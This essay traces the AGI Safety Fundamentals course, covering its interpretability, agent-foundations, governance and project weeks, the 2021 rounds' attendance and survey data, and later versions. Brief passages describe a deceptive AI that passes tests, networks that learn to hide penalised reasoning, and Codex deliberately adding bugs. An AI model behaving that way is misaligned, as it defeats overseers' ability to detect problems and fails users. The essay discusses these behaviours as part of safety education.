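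Week 6 covered interpretability and MIRI's work, which Ngo grouped as attempts at "shifting the paradigm" of AI research. They have little else in common, since interpretability researchers study existing networks, whereas MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical theory of agents in general.

*Zoom In* (2020; 35 minutes), by Chris Olah and colleagues, introduces interpretability. They examined a network that recognises images, found individual neurons (the units that make up the network) that respond to recognisable things such as curves or wheels, and traced the connections between them. One neuron detects cars by combining signals for windows at the top of an area and wheels at the bottom. People can check this explanation by reading the numbers in the network.

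Other neurons are harder to interpret, such as one in the same network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Explaining one part of an image network was also far from understanding the plans of an AGI.

Evan Hubinger's summary, *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019; 25 minutes), connects this work to alignment. If people could read a network's reasoning, they might catch a deceptive AI before using it, even if it behaved perfectly in every test. They might also study a network to find out what it has learned about the world, without letting it act. In the later copy, Ngo warns that if developers also use these tools in training, and penalise a network for a bad pattern of thought they can see, it may learn to do the same thing in a way they can't see.

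The other two readings are on MIRI's research. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015; 30 minutes), Nate Soares argues that researchers should first work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, because if they can't do even that, they don't yet understand the problem. People knew in principle how a computer could play perfect chess long before any computer could play well, but nobody had a comparable description of a safe, generally intelligent agent.

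Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain part of the reason in *Embedded Agents* (2018; 25 minutes). The standard mathematical theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and affects it only through the controls. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, can change itself, and consists of parts that might work against each other. The standard theory does not describe how such an agent should reason or make decisions.

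Ngo later warned participants that agent foundations research has weaker links to existing systems than the methods of the previous weeks, and that researchers disagree about its relevance to deep learning.

The adapted list has a third subject, AI that keeps producing new challenges and solutions, much as evolution does. It requires participants to read a paper on making such open-ended systems safe and leaves *Zoom In* optional. In one of its exercises, participants name two ways studying an artificial network is easier than studying a brain, and two ways it is harder.

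### Week 7: governance

Even a complete technical solution would not help if developers did not use it. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020; 25 minutes) covers the institutions and decisions that would affect whether they use it. Dafoe argues that since nobody knows which decisions will matter most, much of the value of early work comes from building a field of people ready to advise when those decisions are made.

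Dafoe also separates misuse and accidents from structural risks, such as competition that pushes everyone to take fewer precautions. In the later copy, Ngo says he usually avoids calling misalignment an "accident", because an AI that misbehaves deliberately is very different from a machine that breaks.

Jesse Clifton treats governance mainly as a problem of cooperation (2019; 25 minutes). Two countries with powerful AI might both prefer an agreement to a war, yet fail to reach a deal because neither can trust the other to keep it. AI might help if it let countries make promises they could not break. The same ability would make their threats more believable, so it could also make conflict worse.

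The other readings are Luke Muehlhauser's account of AI governance work funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2020; 15 minutes) and Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019; 60 minutes). Muehlhauser identifies some useful work but is unsure which policy goals would do more good than harm. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. One might be a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The assigned part stops just before his section on preventive policing, so it omits his most controversial remedy, extensive surveillance.

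The adapted list instead requires an article on accidents, misuse and structural risks, and 14 pages on politics from a research agenda by Dafoe's institute. The readings by Clifton and Bostrom are optional here, as is a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to share any enormous profits. In an exercise, participants consider where humanity responded to threats such as nuclear weapons and pandemics better or worse than they would have expected.

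One week on governance was not enough for people who wanted to work on policy, so during the summer round EA Cambridge gave some groups a short governance curriculum in place of the last three weeks. If the summer topics were in the same order as the adapted list, those groups still studied learning from humans but skipped amplification, debate and interpretability. In October, Ngo shared a rough list of governance readings to replace weeks 5 to 7 in the next round. By the end of November, a separate course had replaced this arrangement. *AI Governance Course* describes an 11-week programme with eight weeks of readings, though its author has since removed the original curriculum.

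By late 2022, Ngo had given interpretability its own week in the main course and combined agent foundations, governance and careers in week 7. The course no longer included Bostrom's paper, Muehlhauser's was optional, and participants chose one of three short posts on agent foundations. Week 7 briefly introduced each subject, and Ngo directed anyone who wanted to evaluate particular policies to the governance course.

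### Week 8: the project

After week 7, participants spent four weeks on a project of their own and then presented it to their group. Ngo wanted them to "practice taking an intellectually productive stance towards AGI safety", by which he meant making a first step towards contributing instead of only discussing other people's ideas. He thought this was especially worthwhile in a new field with a lot left to explore.

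The later copy recommends spending at least ten hours on the project and suggests three overlapping kinds: learning technical skills, explaining existing research, and exploring something new. A beginner could train a first neural network, while someone more experienced could reproduce the experiments of Christiano and colleagues in a simpler setting. Others could criticise one of the readings or make forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

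For the third kind, Ngo suggested looking for cases where a language model can do what the user wants but doesn't. His example was OpenAI's Codex, which sometimes added new bugs when the user's code already contained a subtle one, apparently to match the user's style.

Ten hours is very little time for original research, and many summer participants wanted more. Ngo accepted that many projects would take longer and encouraged people to present unfinished work. He preferred them to spend their time on the project and discuss it informally rather than prepare a polished presentation.

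## How the first two rounds ran and what participants reported

### The pilot

Erwan and Ngo first tried the course on leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. Ten signed up. Ngo led one discussion group of five, and Evan Hubinger, whose work on inner alignment appears in later versions of the curriculum, led the other. The groups met for seven weeks between January and March 2021. The organisers wanted to test the curriculum and to train the ten leaders so they could facilitate later rounds.

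The size of the pilot is uncertain. Erwan reported ten participants, but Jamie B (2022), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, put the figure at 15. The organiser of the Cambridge reading group remembered a trial with a couple of groups in Cambridge, not an international one. Erwan gave no ratings or attendance figures for the pilot, saying only that the organisers learnt a lot and that Ngo made significant revisions.

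The pilot showed that people running groups could also have large gaps in their knowledge. The participant who had never considered that AGI might lack large-scale goals was probably one of the leaders, because they took part in this round.

### Applications and matching

EA Cambridge opened applications for the summer round in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 but received 268 by one of his counts and 258 by another. The reading group's organiser later remembered 230. Erwan thought lockdowns might explain part of the demand, since many people were looking for things to do online.

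He accepted 168 participants, a little under two-thirds of the applicants, and had 28 facilitators. Ngo's October announcement, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, mentions "around 150 participants and 25 facilitators", which may be a looser count. Jamie B gave 230 participants for the second round, but that matches the number of applicants the organiser remembered, so it is probably a count of applicants. The calculations below use Erwan's figures because they are the most detailed.

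The organisers formed the groups as follows:

1. They ranked participants and facilitators by their knowledge of AI safety, their skill in machine learning and how far they were into their careers.
2. They divided the ranked participants into sets of 15 and gave each set three facilitators of similar rank.
3. Everyone in a set filled in an online form with the times they were free each week.
4. A program by Thomas Woodside, who helped with the round, searched the answers for three times that would suit three groups of five.

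Steps 1 and 3 both had problems. The application form had open questions, such as what people wanted to learn about AI safety. Some applicants wrote a lot and others wrote one sentence, so Erwan found it hard to judge their backgrounds. He thought he had probably rejected some good candidates because their answers were short. The scheduling website showed people in India only one hour of each day. For people in California, the column headed Sunday continued into Monday without a label. Some people also thought the form covered only the first week.

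Five of the 28 facilitators led two groups, so there were 33 groups, with an average of about five participants each. By Erwan's rough categories, only four facilitators had a doctorate in machine learning or worked in it professionally. The 15 who answered a survey afterwards had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the round began. EA Cambridge offered facilitators a guide with prompts for each week and an hour of training in which they practised handling a difficult discussion.

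### The summer round

The round began in mid-July with Ngo's talk on machine learning. The groups then met for 90 minutes a week for seven weeks. Some facilitators had participants spend the first ten minutes writing questions and voting on them. Others asked a participant to summarise the week's readings and chair the discussion.

AI safety researchers gave five talks, which drew about 30 people each. Participants who didn't attend mostly said it was because of their time zone or short notice. Two social events attracted about ten people each. An app paired interested participants at random for weekly conversations, but its free version could match only 24 of the roughly 200 people in the programme.

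The ten-hour project at the end was optional. One participant wrote a paper on using AI to help with AI safety, and felt much more likely to approach researchers as a result.

About 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions (six of the seven). The reading group's organiser later compared completion rates of 75% to 80% for these courses with about 20% for large open online courses. This comparison makes the Cambridge course look better than it should, because anyone can quickly enrol in an open course, whereas these participants had applied, been selected and agreed to meet a small group every week. Attendance also varied between groups, and Erwan reported that a few dwindled to nothing while others thrived.

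### Ratings and complaints

By mid-November 2021, 83 participants had filled in the feedback form, 49% of those accepted. They gave these ratings out of 10:

| What they rated | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the programme | 8.51 | 1.30 |
| Their facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Talks | 7.76 | 1.32 |
| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
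| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. People who enjoyed a course are more likely to fill in a form about it, so the averages are probably higher than they would be if everyone in the round had responded. The differences between rows are more useful, since largely the same people answered for each row.

The exercises got the lowest ratings, probably because most facilitators never brought them up, so participants saw little point in doing them. The project rating is harder to interpret because most of the low scores came from people who had not completed a project, which also helps explain why opinions varied so much. Those who did one often valued having a deadline and an audience, though many wanted a collaborator or more help from their group or an expert. One participant wanted a 15-minute conversation about whether an idea was realistic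 before starting on it.

Participants valued the discussions partly because they gave them a deadline for the reading. Several also said it helped to meet people who treated the subject as a real concern rather than science fiction. One thought the curriculum was very good but wrote that "probably the largest benefit was in being part of a community". Participants spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, while the reading and discussion were planned to take 3.5.

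A few people found the readings abstract or "philosophical" and wanted more about current machine learning, which Ngo's later replacements gave more attention. Another participant complained that some material, particularly a research agenda on AI governance, seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions instead of conveying knowledge. That agenda is required reading in *Technical AI Safety Reading List* but not in the October version, which is one more sign that the list preserves much of the summer course.

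More worryingly, participants often said they were still confused about ideas that much of the course depends on, including inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification, debate, and "mesa-optimisers" (Hubinger and colleagues' term for trained optimisers). One participant had thought deceptive AI and mesa-optimisers were "all fancy words for distribution shift", the familiar problem of a system meeting conditions unlike those it was trained in. By the end, this person thought the ideas had some merit but was still confused.

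Nobody tested what participants had learnt, so the summer figures measure how people felt about the course, not how well they could explain inner alignment afterwards. Erwan listed a survey of participants' understanding as a possible improvement.

### Did the course change people's minds?

Of those who answered, 42% were more concerned about the risks of future AI than before the course, 49% were as concerned as before, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. People who had become more concerned said they now understood more ways things could go wrong, saw few concrete paths to safety, or had realised how few researchers worked on the problem. Those who had become less concerned felt they understood the subject better, but had also noticed how much researchers disagreed.

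The readings mostly argue for concern, so one would expect participants to become more concerned. That shift doesn't show whether they had weighed the arguments well. Most respondents also started out sympathetic. They later estimated that, before the course, they were already more likely than not to pursue a career in AI safety.

In the survey's most striking result, respondents put their likelihood of pursuing a safety career at an average of 57.5% before the programme and 68.0% after it. Erwan asked for both numbers in the form they filled in at the end, because applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get in. But this meant people had to remember how likely they had thought a safety career was several months earlier, and someone who has just finished a course they liked may remember having been less committed than they were.

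Then there are the 85 participants who did not reply. If their likelihood did not change at all, the average rise for the whole round is:

(83 × 10.5 + 85 × 0) / 168 = 5.2 percentage points

With Ngo's total of 150 participants, the average rise would be 5.8 points. This assumes no change among those who did not reply, and nobody knows whether that is right. Some may have been just as enthusiastic but too busy to fill in a form. Others may have dropped out because they had lost interest. An average fall of about 10 points in the likelihood among those who did not reply would cancel the whole rise.

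There was also no comparison group. People who apply for a course on AI safety are often already moving towards the field, and some would have become more committed over those months without it. Erwan could have compared participants with similar applicants he had turned away for lack of facilitators, though he would have had to persuade them to answer a survey even though they hadn't taken the course.

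Surveying people before and after the course does not solve the problem by itself. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* gives results from a 2022 version at Harvard, where the average answer to a question about considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 to 7.4 out of 10. But only about 45% of people answered the first survey and 65% the second, and about 40% left the programme in between. Some of the rise probably came from less interested people leaving, as the organisers acknowledged.

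Judging the course by an average also means counting every move towards a safety career as a success. One summer participant had toyed with the idea for five years and became much more certain that it was not the right path, "at least not now". This person may have gained as much from the course as the participant who found it easier to plan leaving a job. Erwan thought many participants might do more good working on other problems, and wanted this made clearer in the next round.

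The 15 facilitators who replied thought that an average of 1.5 people per group were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety. They did not estimate how many of those people would have done so without the course.

### What the organisers got wrong

Erwan published a long list of mistakes and thought a proper team would have prevented many of them. He handled most of the administration himself. During the discussions, he spent much of his time finding other groups for people who had missed a session.

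He did not explain the projects properly until about week 6, because the organisers had not decided what they would look like. A talk on how research leads to practical results came near the end of the project period, too late for most people to use it. With few social events and no closing session for everyone, the programme "kind of ebbed away".

For the next round, Erwan planned to recruit a team, ask applicants more specific questions and give details of the projects from the start. He wanted to move people out of badly matched or shrinking groups sooner. He also planned more social events, local groups that could meet in person, and a careers fair to end the programme. One participant had noticed that few of the speakers were women, and Erwan agreed that the next round should include more. Of the participants who answered the survey, 82% were men.

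### What followed

The next round began in January 2022 with separate tracks for alignment and governance. EA Cambridge received 450 applications for the alignment track and offered 342 places. Jamie B's figure of 520 participants for the round probably includes both tracks. Facilitators could now accept an £800 payment, which Erwan hoped would let people with the right knowledge take part regardless of their finances.

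This round produced better evidence about careers, because the organisers later looked up what people had done. They estimated that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were admitted, compared with 123 about two years later. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and the organisers believed most of them would not have gone into AI safety without the course. So even by the organisers' own judgement, the course mostly helped people who already wanted to work in the field. The field also grew quickly in those two years, which would have created jobs for some of them anyway.

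*AI safety university groups* lists nine universities that ran the curriculum in spring 2022, including Oxford, Stanford and MIT. Ngo wrote a sequel, Alignment 201, for people who had finished the first course and also studied deep learning and reinforcement learning. In the second half, participants choose between agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and ways of eliciting a model's knowledge. Ngo advised most future researchers to get more practical experience of machine learning before reading the whole sequel.

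In August 2022 the team that ran the Cambridge courses founded BlueDot Impact. They wanted an organisation that could focus solely on courses, according to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*. At first they kept most of Ngo's design. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still goes from AGI to misaligned goals, then to breaking up tasks, interpretability and governance, but no longer has a week on threat models.

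BlueDot Impact has since divided this material between two courses. *AGI Strategy*, where most people now start, opens with the race to build AGI and what drives AI progress. It then covers loss of control alongside authoritarianism and biological weapons, whereas Ngo's third week was almost entirely about misaligned AI. A later unit includes a part on objections, similar to what Erwan had wondered about adding in 2021. *Technical AI Safety* covers training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour, interpretability and defences built on the assumption that some harm will get through. BlueDot strongly recommends taking the strategy course first, which keeps the old order of arguments before proposals.

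Participants still read on their own and then meet online with a facilitator, but now in groups of about eight, for two hours, and they can finish either course within a week if they do five hours a day. The courses no longer include the long project, which in 2024 was still the part with the largest fall in attendance, according to BlueDot Impact's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. People now finish by planning what to do next, and those who complete the technical course can apply separately to do a project with an expert. Erwan's question of whether to admit many people or a promising few still has no simple answer. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people but rejects more than half of the applications to its strategy course.

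The MIT course has changed the format more than the order of topics. In 2026, MAIA, the student group that runs it, still begins with machine learning and forecasts, followed by outer alignment, inner alignment, threat models, technical methods and governance. But students do no work between meetings, a practice that goes back to the 2022 adaptation by the Harvard and MIT groups, in which everyone read a text in silence, discussed it, and then read the next one. The Harvard organisers had tried setting the readings as homework and found that people understood less, possibly because they rushed through them just before the meeting. A drawback of reading together was that the slowest readers took about one and a half times as long as the fastest. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, about ten students now meet in person with two facilitators during term, and the group provides dinner.
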